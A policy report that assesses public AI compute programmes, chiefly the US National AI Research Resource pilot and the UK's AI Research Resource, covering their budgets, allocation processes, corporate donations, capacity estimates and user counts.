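# The track record of public, cooperative and decentralised AI compute

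## What are public, cooperative and decentralised AI compute, and how can their record be judged?

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and the hardware that supplies it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that five private companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Governments, universities and online communities have tried other arrangements. Public compute is compute that governments fund and a defined group of outside users may use, whoever owns the machines. In a compute cooperative, the members who use the machines also own and govern the organisation. A decentralised compute network pools the computers of many independent owners and often pays them in its own digital token. These categories can overlap with sovereign compute programmes, which are state programmes that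 aim to give a country compute under its own control, often for its industry.

### Why universities and small firms struggle to buy compute

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, often billions of numbers, until its output fits the training data. Running the trained model takes further computation for every answer. Developers train and run most AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at the same time. More training compute has historically produced more capable models, according to *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025), and developers have spent more on compute as a result. The training compute of notable models doubles roughly every five months, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026). Industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024.

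The chips are expensive because demand is high and few firms can supply them. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, and companies such as Microsoft and Amazon house them in data centres. Buying is cheaper than renting for anyone who can keep a machine in steady use for years. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) prices a machine with eight A100s, an older Nvidia GPU, at under $200,000 to own and about $650,000 to reserve on Amazon's cloud for five years. But a buyer has to pay the whole sum upfront and needs people to run the machine.

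Renters pay by the GPU-hour, meaning one GPU used for one hour. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of an Nvidia H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At the March price, renting 64 H100s for a year cost about $1.3 million. Half the providers that SemiAnalysis approached for a cluster of that size had sold out. Most large sellers also prefer contracts of at least a year, which suits laboratories poorly if they need only a few weeks of experiments. SemiAnalysis brokers some of these rentals, so it sees real deals but also has a stake in the market. By mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Anthropic, one of the largest buyers,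 spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions about their access to compute. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud compute. Some waited two or three days for a turn on their university's machines. The sample was small and recruited through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, though Allen and Taufer were still relying on figures like these in November 2026. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined conference papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products, and similarly found a median of four GPUs per accepted paper.

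People plan experiments around the compute they can get, so neither figure measures need. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, comes closer to measuring it. Thousands of researchers and students adapt or run existing models, which typically requires four to eight H100s. Few need hundreds of GPUs for weeks. A modest public programme can therefore help many researchers and still do nothing for a group that wants to train a large model from scratch.

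### How to count compute

GPU-hours are convenient for awarding and selling machine time, but an hour on a new chip does far more work than an hour on an old one. The size of a training run is therefore usually given in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the conversion is:

FLOP = GPUs × peak speed × fraction of peak achieved × seconds

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that the manufacturer quotes for each chip. Real jobs run slower because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% of peak as typical for large training runs, and uses ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, as an example. Training took about 2,500 GPU-days, or 60,000 GPU-hours, on Nvidia's V100, a chip with a peak of 125 trillion operations per second. At an assumed 30% of peak, the total is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

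The largest training runs now take tens of millions of GPU-hours. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 GPU peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. At 40% of that speed, 10²⁶ FLOP takes roughly 70 million GPU-hours, or about 8,000 H100s running for a year. By contrast, Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that four A100s could train Pythia-1B, a small language model, in 18 days, or about 1,700 GPU-hours.

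Official figures need careful reading because governments often describe a machine by its peak speed in exaflops (10¹⁸ operations per second), which doesn't show how long anyone runs it. The figure is also higher when the vendor quotes it for a less precise number format. Counting in H100-equivalents avoids part of the difficulty by converting a mixed stock of chips into the number of H100s with the same performance, although Epoch AI cautions that real performance varies with the job. Utilisation is the share of a machine's available time or capacity that is in use, and the two can differ, since a machine can have every hour booked while each job reaches only a third of peak speed.

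### What "public" can mean

*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, defines public compute by its funding. Other organisations want more than public funding. The Mozilla Foundation wants public AI to produce open, shared resources and to favour uses that commerce neglects, and the think tank Common Wealth argues for public ownership. Much of the disagreement disappears when four questions are considered separately: who pays, who owns the machine, who operates it, and who decides its use. The answers differ considerably between three common arrangements.

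| | Voucher for a private cloud | National machine run by a university | State-owned company that sells to anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The state pays part, the user the rest | The state | The state as investor, then customers |
| Who owns the machine | The cloud company | A public funder or the university | The company, and through it the state |
| Who operates it | The cloud company | The university | The company |
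| Who decides its use | The state sets eligibility, the company sets terms, the user picks the job | Reviewers, under the funder's rules | The company's managers, through prices and contracts |

Chinese cities offer the first kind through vouchers that cut the cost of compute for AI start-ups and research by 40–50%, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024). The vouchers count as public compute, although the public owns nothing when they run out. Britain's ARCHER supercomputers, which a centre at the University of Edinburgh manages for the country's researchers, are the second kind. A state-owned company that sells to any customer may be part of a sovereign compute programme, but citizens and researchers may have no more say over its machines than over Amazon's. It is not public compute as defined above, because it reserves no access for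 a defined group.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) distinguishes markets, state control and commons by who holds the right to decide, the last row of the table. Private owners hold it in a market, a central authority holds it under state control, and the community that depends on the resource holds it collectively in a commons. The distinction draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources. By that standard, a national machine that researchers use free of charge is a commons only if they also have a way to change the rules.

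### The forms that compute programmes take

Davies and Vipra used desk research, two roundtables and interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts to sort government schemes into four groups.

| Family | What the state does | Their examples | Weaknesses they name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct provision, generalist | Funds large machines for many kinds of science | US Department of Energy supercomputers; Europe's EuroHPC | Spreads money thinly across types of compute; large projects are hard to coordinate and specify |
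| Direct provision, AI-focused | Funds GPU machines designed for AI work | The UK's AI Research Resource; the US National AI Research Resource | Can entrench monopolies without other measures to shape the market |
| Decentralised provision | Supports networks of smaller regional facilities, public or private | India's Open Cloud Compute; data centres owned by Chinese cities | Unproven at national scale; ignores chip design and manufacture |
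| Market-based provision | Subsidises access to commercial providers | Subsidies under the IndiaAI mission | May simply subsidise incumbents; leaves supply-chain dependence as it was |

These categories overlap. Davies and Vipra class the American resource as direct provision, but they report that its pilot combined $30 million of federal money with $80 million in contributions from companies. Most of the schemes they studied are similar hybrids. Companies often contribute chips, cloud credits or services instead of cash.

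Because the classification starts from government funds, it leaves out two forms. One is member-owned compute, in which universities or firms buy a machine together, share its costs and decide who uses it. The other is the decentralised compute network, in which participants keep and run their own machines and customers pay for the work. Whoever writes the network's software and payment rules has much of the control over how it operates. Such a network differs from "decentralised provision" in the table, which refers to facilities supported by a government.

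### Three kinds of concentration

Concentration means that a few companies or states hold most compute, or most of the power to decide its use. Concentration of ownership (who holds the chips) is different from concentration of supply (who designs and makes them). A government that buys 10,000 Nvidia GPUs for its universities makes ownership slightly less concentrated but also adds to Nvidia's sales.

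Concentration of decisions concerns who determines what the chips do, and it can be higher or lower than concentration of ownership. Cloud companies own much hardware that others direct, and Epoch AI judges that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, the development and running of the most advanced models. Conversely, SemiAnalysis describes four- or five-year contracts under which AI laboratories take over very large clusters, and even help design them, while a smaller cloud company remains the owner. This would appear as diversity in an ownership table. By contrast, a voucher may let a small firm choose what to run without changing who owns or makes the chips.

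### Four tests and six grades of evidence

The record of any of these arrangements can be judged on governance, safety practice, access and concentration.

Governance covers who writes the rules for allocation (awarding machine time to projects), whether users or outsiders are represented, and whether the public can see decisions and conflicts of interest. Safety practice covers how the operator deals with dangerous or careless work by screening projects, setting conditions, and monitoring and stopping jobs. Davies and Vipra found that open publication and particular licences were the most common conditions that programmes required or were considering, but neither does much to stop a harmful project.

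Access means who gets machine time in practice, how much, and after how long a wait. Eligibility alone can be misleading. ACCESS, a US programme that allocates time on academic supercomputers, has served more than 2,000 institutions across all 50 states. But Allen and Taufer report that between 2014 and 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive group, made up about 71% of users of the national machines and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. The test for concentration is whether ownership, chip supply or decision-making has become less concentrated, and by how much.

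For each test it matters who produced a figure, since programmes report mostly on themselves. It also matters what kind of figure it is. From weakest to strongest:

1. Announced capacity shows intent. Governments in the Global South announced over $200 billion of sovereign AI commitments between 2024 and 2026, by the count of Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*, who warn that spending data for such projects are "often incomplete or promotional".

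2. Installed capacity shows that the chips exist and could do work. It leaves open whether anyone uses them.

3. Awarded hours show that a programme has found users. Some hours may go unspent, and an hour of machine time is an input to research, not a result. Hao and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the number of GPUs and citations, and a stronger one with total computing speed, but laboratories with more compute also tend to have more money and better reputations. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), on papers from leading language-processing conferences, reaches the conclusion in its title.

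4. User surveys can show whether the hours were useful, and what people still lack. Those who won time are the likeliest to answer, and they have a reason to want the programme to continue.

5. Independent evaluation puts the programme's records in front of someone with no stake in them. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, proposes that shared facilities publish their utilisation, report failures and dependencies as well as spending and hours, and have renewal depend on evidence and independent review.

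6. Comparison with what would have happened anyway is the strongest evidence. For access, an evaluator could follow applicants who narrowly won machine time and those who narrowly missed it, and see how many of the losers found compute elsewhere. For concentration, the comparison has to allow for a moving baseline. New global AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that pace a public machine equal to 1% of the world's new capacity when a government orders it would equal about 0.4% if it arrived a year later.

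## What has the US National AI Research Resource delivered?

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and teachers in the United States time on government-funded computers, along with cloud credits, AI models and software that companies donate. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, leads the programme. NAIRR owns no supercomputer. Universities, national laboratories and companies run the machines, and NSF and its partners decide which projects may use part of them.

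### From a $2.6 billion plan to a $30 million budget

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 required NSF and the White House science office to form a task force to study whether a national AI research resource was feasible and how to build it. The task force began work in June 2021 with seats for 12 technical experts, four each from government, universities and private organisations, according to NSF. In its final report in January 2023, it proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years, including $2.25 billion on computers, data and other resources. An organisation to run the programme would cost $55–65 million a year.

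The Task Force called its governance model "cooperative stewardship". One federal agency houses the programme, a steering committee drawn from several agencies sets its direction, and an organisation outside government runs its daily operations.

NSF launched a two-year pilot in January 2024, using existing supercomputers and company gifts, before Congress had funded anything on that scale. For the 2026 fiscal year, the House bill included $25 million for the pilot and the Senate bill $30 million, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025) and *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025). Congress settled on $30 million, according to budget summaries from the University of Colorado and Federal Budget IQ. Davies and Vipra had given the same figure for the federal share of the pilot, so the appropriation appears to continue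 the pilot rather than move towards the Task Force's plan.

The Task Force's plan averages about $430 million a year, so $30 million is 7% of the annual average. At the March 2026 rental price of $2.35 per GPU-hour, $30 million would rent about 1,450 H100s for a year, and $430 million would rent about 21,000. The whole NSF office that houses NAIRR, which also funds academic computing, software and networks, spent only $249 million on awards in fiscal 2025, according to NSF (2026).

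The $30 million understates the public contribution, because NSF pays for most of the machines from other budgets. The largest is the Leadership-Class Computing Facility, a $457 million project led by the Texas Advanced Computing Center. NSF funded it in July 2024 and expected it to open in fiscal 2027, according to *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025). It will serve all of science and engineering, so NAIRR users will compete for time with climate modellers and astronomers.

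The next budget is uncertain. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) promises to move NAIRR beyond the pilot stage but proposes to cut the agency's total AI spending from $965 million in fiscal 2025 to $655 million. Such requests are a poor guide to what Congress will approve, though. For 2026, Congress gave NSF more than twice what the president had asked for.

### The operations centre

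The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. NSF kept it open and looked for a long-term operator. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that in September 2026 NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run the NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The universities that host the two centers each had a member on the Task Force that drew up the original plan, though NSF chose the operator through an open competition.

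The centre will build a single web portal, support and train users, coordinate the organisations that supply machines, and gradually take over the pilot's functions. NSF's rules for the award, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), bar the centre from using the money to buy or operate the main computers, and from running competitions to choose which computers join. Its budget of $7 million a year is about an eighth of what the Task Force wanted for the same role. NSF has adopted much of the structure the Task Force proposed, but without the purchasing power.

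An NSF programme office will oversee the centre, review it after 24 months and decide whether to renew it for another five years. The centre must set up a forum in which users elect a chair and a board. Users will have a formal way to complain and advise, but NSF and the other agencies will still set the programme's goals and requirements. By the standard Garrido-Merchán borrows from Ostrom, NAIRR remains a state programme that consults its users rather than a commons.

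### How a researcher gets time

Academic and non-profit organisations of any size can apply, and some companies may be eligible. The work must involve AI, and everyone on the team must work through an eligible organisation in the United States. Only a few machines require US citizenship. The team has to make its research products openly available. Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, and Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, set out the same steps for a full research request:

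1. The applicant submits a proposal of up to three pages, at any time of year. It covers the scientific goal, the compute needed, the support needed and the team's experience.
2. At least two reviewers assess it in a roughly monthly round, with a soft deadline on the 15th. They consider its fit with NAIRR's focus areas, its feasibility, the team's readiness and the estimate of compute.
3. A matching committee assigns approved projects to machines. Every organisation that supplies a resource has a representative on it, and the committee can change the machine or the number of hours.
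4. The applicant gets an answer within three months, then waits another one to three weeks for access.
5. The team uses its time within 12 months and reports on its progress.

Much of the advice is about calculating how much computing time to request. In one sample request that Michael and Middelkoop reproduce, the applicants knew from earlier work that a single training run of their model took about 500 GPU-hours on an A100. They planned 200 runs, divided them between two machines, and asked for 50,000 GPU-hours on one and 25,000 hours on specialised Intel chips on the other. This approach is sensible for a team that has done similar runs, but a newcomer may have no earlier results on which to base an estimate.

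Start-up awards address that problem. They give access to one machine for up to three months. Applicants fill in an online form and can attach a one-page document, and reviewers answer within two weeks. Teachers can apply separately for courses and short training programmes, but their proposals are as long as those for research. A class of 150 students who each need a GPU for ten hours a week over two weeks would ask for 3,000 GPU-hours. In 2025, NSF also added "Deep Partnerships", in which a company or non-profit donor works directly with selected projects and sets its own deadlines and expectations.

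Donors also have a role in ordinary allocations through the matching committee. An applicant who wants only government-funded machines can ask to have the request hidden from non-government partners, which is useful for a team that studies a donor's products or competes with it. But a team that needs a company's cloud or models has to let that company see the request.

Neither guide describes an appeals process. Applications are open all year, so a refused team can presumably revise its proposal and resubmit it. A successful team that needs more time can ask for a supplement.

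NSF can also steer the programme by changing its focus areas. At the January 2024 launch, the pilot's priorities were safe, secure and trustworthy AI, health care, and the sustainability of the environment and infrastructure (NSF, 2025). Michael and Middelkoop's September 2025 list still included interpretability, security and trust, but health care and the environment were no longer separate areas. Automation, simulation and workforce training were new. Projects outside the focus areas can still get computing time, as a second priority.

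### What the project counts leave out

The first open call drew more than 150 requests (Antypas, 2024, *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot*). One researcher who answered an early NSF survey of needs wrote, "We barely have enough to train the smallest models." CDO Magazine reported that the first awards went to 35 projects. The programme has grown steadily since, according to counts from the operations centre's host and from NSF, including NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*.

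| Date | Count | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | More than 600 requests; 350 approved projects in 42 states | Antypas, NSF |
| September 2025 | More than 400 research teams and educators in 48 states | NSF |
| Early 2026 | More than 600 research teams and 6,000 students in all 50 states | NSF |
| September 2026 | More than 800 research projects | NSF |
| September 2026 | About 900 research teams and educators | Bruch, San Diego Supercomputer Center |

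The two September 2026 figures may differ only because one includes educators. All the figures are running totals since 2024, so they don't show how many teams have computing time now.

The April 2025 figures imply that at most 58% of requests had succeeded. Some of the others were probably still under review, and Antypas did not say how many the reviewers had refused. The later headline counts omit requests, so the rise from 350 to 800 projects does not show whether the programme was meeting a larger or smaller share of demand.

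A count of projects also doesn't show the size of each award. David Baker, a Nobel laureate in chemistry at the University of Washington, received 5,000 hours on a Texas machine, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. Another project may have a three-month start-up award or hundreds of thousands of hours. The count also doesn't show how many of their awarded hours projects used.

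Coverage of all 50 states is weak evidence of fair access, since most of the computing time may still go to R1 universities, as it did on ACCESS. An outsider could find better evidence on the NAIRR website, which names the lead researcher, institution and machine for every award. Two other sources come from people who run the programme. David Hart, who works on the pilot's allocations, has published slides of its statistics, *NAIRR Pilot Statistics and Opportunities* (2025), and NSF has issued a two-year progress update.

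NSF mostly reports NAIRR's results through examples. A team at the AI Institute for Resilient Agriculture used NAIRR to train a model that identifies crop pests on more than 134 million pairs of images and text. Cornell researchers built KnotGym, a simulated environment in which AI models tie and untie knots, and presented it at a leading AI conference. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette showed how an attacker could make coding assistants insert hidden malicious code.

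These outputs are real, but NSF selected them, and a list of successes doesn't show how often an award leads to a publication. NSF says that many teams would have found their research "difficult or impossible" without NAIRR. That is plausible given how few GPUs most academics have, but testing it would require tracking the applicants who didn't receive awards. Antypas said a full NAIRR would need both near-term and long-term assessment. The operations centre is now responsible for defining success metrics within NSF's goals, so the operator will help choose the measures of its own performance.

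### How much compute the programme has

The best outside estimate of NAIRR's capacity is from 2024, when CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, added up the peak speeds of six federally funded systems. The total was 3.77 exaflops, which CSET converted to about 5,000 H100-equivalents. Using the more common figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second for an H100 gives about 3,800.

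Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, supplied 87.5% of the capacity and was due to shut down in October 2024. Without Summit, CSET's total falls to about 625 H100-equivalents. Not all of that was available, because many of the machines were already nearly full with other scientific work.

CSET also estimated how much computation AI teams had received. By June 2024, the pilot had awarded about 3.3 million hours on GPUs or nodes (a node is one server, which may contain several GPUs). CSET left out 750,000 of those hours because the pilot had not assigned them to a particular machine, and converted the rest to 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at peak speed. At CSET's conversion rate, this equals about 1.2 million H100-hours, or 135 H100s running for a year. The converted hours were under 3% of what the stated capacity could produce in a year. Renting the equivalent H100 time at the March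 2026 price would cost just under $3 million.

CSET judged that the total could train a model such as GPT-3.5 once, if a single project used all of it at perfect efficiency. At a more realistic 30–50% of peak performance, the teams could together carry out 1–1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Training Grok-3 took more than 60 times as many. Meta planned to buy over 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024.

University centres have added much better hardware since then. Dahan and colleagues' list from January 2026 contains 1,360 H100s and similar chips at five centres, including 608 in Texas and 456 in Illinois, plus about 900 older A100s. This is more than twice what remained in 2024 without Summit, but still far below the original headline figure. The newer chips can also run some current AI methods that Summit's cannot. NAIRR shares these machines with other programmes, so its users could have at most 1,360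 H100-class chips from these centres. The January list omits Summit, although NSF still names it among the federal contributions.

### What companies gave

Company gifts fill part of the gap. NSF lists 28 partners outside government, most of which contribute software, data, training or advice. The largest pledges of money's worth, and several that donors expressed in other units, are:

| Donor | Pledge |
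|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 million, including $24 million of computing on its DGX Cloud |
| Microsoft | $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud |
| Datavant | $2.6 million of access to data-linkage software and staff |
| Vocareum | $2.4 million of notebooks and cloud resources for 20,000 students |
| OpenAI | Up to $1.25 million in model credits and accounts |
| Voltage Park | One million H100 GPU-hours |
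| EleutherAI | 100,000 GPU-hours |
| Amazon | Cloud credits for at least 20 research projects |
| Anthropic | Access to its Claude model for 10 researchers on climate projects |

With two smaller pledges of $500,000 each, the gifts that have a dollar value total about $57 million, and Nvidia and Microsoft account for 87% of that. A dollar of credit is probably worth less than a dollar of cash, because it can buy only the donor's services at the donor's prices. Gifts in GPU-hours are easier to judge. NSF announced one million H100-hours from Voltage Park, a cloud company. That is close to the total for all of the pilot's first awards that CSET could convert to a common unit, but it would cost only about $2.35 million at the March 2026 price.

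Vocareum alone pledged places for 20,000 students, but NSF counted 6,000 students across the whole programme after two years.

Antypas, who directed the NSF office in charge of the pilot, argued in 2025 that the partnership with companies gave researchers a much wider choice than public machines alone would have. By her count, 80% of the partners' resources were in use, and 172 projects had company resources and 266 had federal ones, with some having both. Some of the largest computing awards depended on companies. Donors also supplied things that a public centre can't easily buy, such as credits for OpenAI's models, and did so quickly. NSF had its main corporate pledges on the day the pilot started, whereas the Texas facility it funded six months later was not due to open until fiscal 2027.

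The drawback is that donors can stop giving. By September 2025, Michael and Middelkoop listed Nvidia's DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as "On Pause", and all three were still paused in Dahan and colleagues' list four months later. Neither list gives a reason. Researchers may have used up what the companies had promised, but new applicants can't get access either way. Microsoft, IBM and Voltage Park were the only cloud providers still available.

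Donors can also influence research without refusing anyone, by choosing which causes to support. Anthropic reserved its original gift for climate projects, and OpenAI directed most of its credits to work on safety, evaluation and the effects of AI on society, which are all reasonable causes. Nvidia and Microsoft also have a commercial reason to donate, because students who learn on their platforms may become customers.

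*Two Years In*, an account by the contributor OpenMined, describes a more cooperative form of support. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, won approval for a partnership with Indiana University on tools that remove identifying details from medical text. The university gets expert help and access to software, which an ordinary award of GPU-hours would not provide.

Government funding also carries risks. Government Executive reports that NSF began terminating grants in large numbers in April 2025, including some on deepfake detection and other AI topics. NSF could reduce NAIRR's dependence on donors by buying cloud time itself, but replacing just the Nvidia and Microsoft computing credits would cost $44 million at the companies' own valuation, or about one and a half times the 2026 appropriation.

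## What has the UK's AI Research Resource delivered?

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives researchers and companies in the United Kingdom free time on supercomputers designed for AI. The government pays for the machines and two universities run them. Unlike NAIRR, which shares computers that serve all of science, AIRR began with its own machines. The largest, Isambard-AI, has 5,448 H100-class chips, four times as many as the five American university centres on NAIRR's January 2026 list.

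### The machines

The University of Bristol runs Isambard-AI, which it built with Nvidia and the computer maker HPE for £225 million, according to its *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. Each chip is an Nvidia GH200, which joins an H100-class GPU to a conventional processor. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the university's supercomputing centre, values each chip at about £25,000 in the university's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*. At that price, the chips account for roughly £136 million, or 60% of the system's cost.

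The university advertises "over 21 exaflops of AI performance" in *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. That is about 3.9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, nearly four times an H100's 16-bit peak, so the figure almost certainly refers to a less precise number format. The machine's 16-bit peak is about 5.4 exaflops.

Bristol delivered its AI supercomputer quickly. The government confirmed the funding in late 2023, early users tried a small first phase in late 2024, and ordinary users gained access in August 2025. The university says machines of this size typically take three to five years. Bristol saved time by housing the computer in prefabricated units instead of constructing a building. However, the machine fell from 11th to 15th in the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers between November 2025 and November 2026, according to *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*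 (Salmon, 2026).

The University of Cambridge ran AIRR's other original machine, Dawn, which had 1,024 Intel GPUs. Its successor, Zenith, uses AMD chips and opened to early users in August 2026. In October, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, replaced Dawn with Zenith in its guidance for applicants. Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide* lists eight GPUs in each server but not the number of servers, so it is unclear how much capacity Zenith adds. Zenith runs conventional simulations as well as AI, and a second government programme, the National Compute Resource, also funds it.

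### The Edinburgh cancellation and the twentyfold pledge

AIRR began under a Conservative government, which also planned a large national supercomputer in Edinburgh. Labour took office in July 2024 and shelved the Edinburgh machine the next month. Salmon notes that the two parties then argued at length over whether the Conservatives had allocated the money.

Labour revived the project in 2025. Its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) earmarked £750 million for Edinburgh and more than £1 billion to make AIRR twenty times larger by 2030. Starting from Isambard-AI alone, that would mean the equivalent of about 109,000 H100s. Capacity would have to double every 12 to 15 months from mid-2025 to reach the target. New global capacity is doubling every nine months, so AIRR's share of the world's compute could shrink even if it meets its target.

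Progress was slow at first. In a written answer to Parliament in April 2026, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan said that both machines had the same number of chips as at their launch in July 2025. Zenith is the first new machine since then, and the Edinburgh computer is still only a plan.

### Who gets time, and who chooses

AIRR has offered awards of very different sizes through four routes. The government describes three of them in *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, and the fourth belongs to Sovereign AI, a £500 million state venture fund.

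| Route | Who can apply | Size of award |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, companies and other UK organisations, including first-time users | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK companies developing AI products | Up to 20,000 GPU-hours over three months |
| Innovator (closed in January 2026) | Larger teams from universities, companies and other organisations | 50,000–150,000 GPU-hours over six months |
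| Sovereign AI | A small number of start-ups that the fund considers strategically significant | Up to 1 million GPU-hours |

Officials control the Gateway route. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* sets out the process:

1. One member of the team from UKRI and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade gives each application a light review. The reviewer considers how novel the use of AI is, what the project will produce and whether it supports government priorities such as the industrial strategy.
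2. The team sorts applications into three tiers.
3. Every two weeks it gives out the available hours, beginning with the top tier. Newcomers to AIRR have priority, and the team draws lots where it needs to.
4. Any remaining hours go to the middle tier, where the team may again draw lots.

Successful applicants should get access about a month after they apply, compared with up to three months plus a further wait for a full NAIRR award. The faster process involves less scrutiny, since one official scores each application, while a full NAIRR request goes to at least two reviewers. The lottery limits how much that official's preferences can affect the outcome, although the official's score still determines who enters it.

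Under British subsidy law, companies also have to pay part of a project's cost. For industrial research, free compute can cover at most 70% of a small firm's eligible costs. If its GPU-hours were worth £20,000, the firm would have to spend at least £8,600 of its own money on staff, software or other eligible costs. A large company developing a product closer to market can cover only 25% of its eligible costs with free compute, so it would have to spend at least £60,000 for the same GPU-hours.

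AIRR has also run temporary calls. The *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) gave university and public-sector researchers one week to propose projects in fundamental AI, biology, materials or defence. An independent panel of AI researchers judged the proposals, and applicants had to show experience of advanced research on GPUs. That favoured established laboratories, whereas Gateway favours newcomers. In July 2026 the government closed an "AI open access" call and opened one for cloud access on the same day, according to govdiff's *AI Research Resource* (2026), a record of changes to government web pages. Sadaf Alam, the chief technology officer of the Bristol centre, had already listed commercial cloud companies among AIRR's suppliers in *AIRRPORT* (2026). AIRR is therefore starting to combine public machines with rented ones.

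Sovereign AI works more like an investor than a research funder. It chooses companies for their technical merit, commercial potential and relevance to British priorities, according to EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI*. Its first six compute awards went to Prima Mente, Cosine, Cursive, Doubleword, Twig Bio and Odyssey. In return, the fund got a right of first refusal on future investments in some of them.

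In its first three months, the fund received over 200 applications from start-ups for more than 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI could supply at most 48 million hours in a year with every chip running constantly. The compute is free, so applicants probably asked for more than they could use. The fund responded in June 2026 by doubling the compute reserved for its companies. Zenith had not yet opened, so at least some of the extra hours presumably came out of what other users could have had.

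### What an award can train

At the peak speed of an H100 and 40% efficiency, an award of 10,000 GPU-hours provides:

10,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 1.44 × 10²² FLOP

A common approximation for the cost of training a language model is:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

A common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a fixed amount of compute is to train on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. Training then takes 120 × parameters² FLOP, so the largest model worth training has √(FLOP ÷ 120) parameters.

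| Award | FLOP | Parameters | Training text | Rental value at $2.35 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 GPU-hours | 1.44 × 10²² | 11 billion | 220 billion tokens | $23,500 |
| 150,000 GPU-hours | 2.16 × 10²³ | 42 billion | 850 billion tokens | $352,500 |
| 1 million GPU-hours | 1.44 × 10²⁴ | 110 billion | 2.2 trillion tokens | $2.35 million |

These are upper limits, because they assume a team spends its whole award on one run that works the first time. Real projects use many of their hours on tests and failed runs. Developers also often train smaller models on much more text, since a small model takes less compute to use once trained. A Gateway award could instead train a 1-billion-parameter model on 2.4 trillion tokens.

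Using 10,000 GPU-hours evenly over three months keeps fewer than five GPUs busy. That is close to the four GPUs that the typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey already had, though AIRR's chips are newer and a team can use many at once for a short time. An Innovator award of 150,000 hours keeps about 34 GPUs busy for six months, which few university groups could otherwise afford. AIRR can support serious research on language models, but it can't compete with the largest companies in training them. Matching the 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok-3 would take more than 460 Innovator awards, or all of Isambard-AI for about a year and a half.

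### How many people have used it

The published counts of projects and users differ because they cover different things.

| Date | Count | Who produced it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | About 900 projects and 2,000 users | Alam | People who came through AIRR's shared application portal after July 2025 |
| Mid-2026 | About 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users | University of Bristol | Isambard-AI's first year |
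| November 2026 | 414 projects at 43 universities | London Economics, as reported by Salmon | University projects in the period of the government's evaluation |

Alam noted that there were more users outside the portal, which probably explains much of the gap between 2,000 and 4,000. The lowest project count leaves out companies and public bodies, and may cover an earlier period. None of the counts shows how the hours were divided. One start-up with a full Sovereign AI award gets as much machine time as 100 Gateway projects, so a few users could account for much of the use even if there are many users in total.

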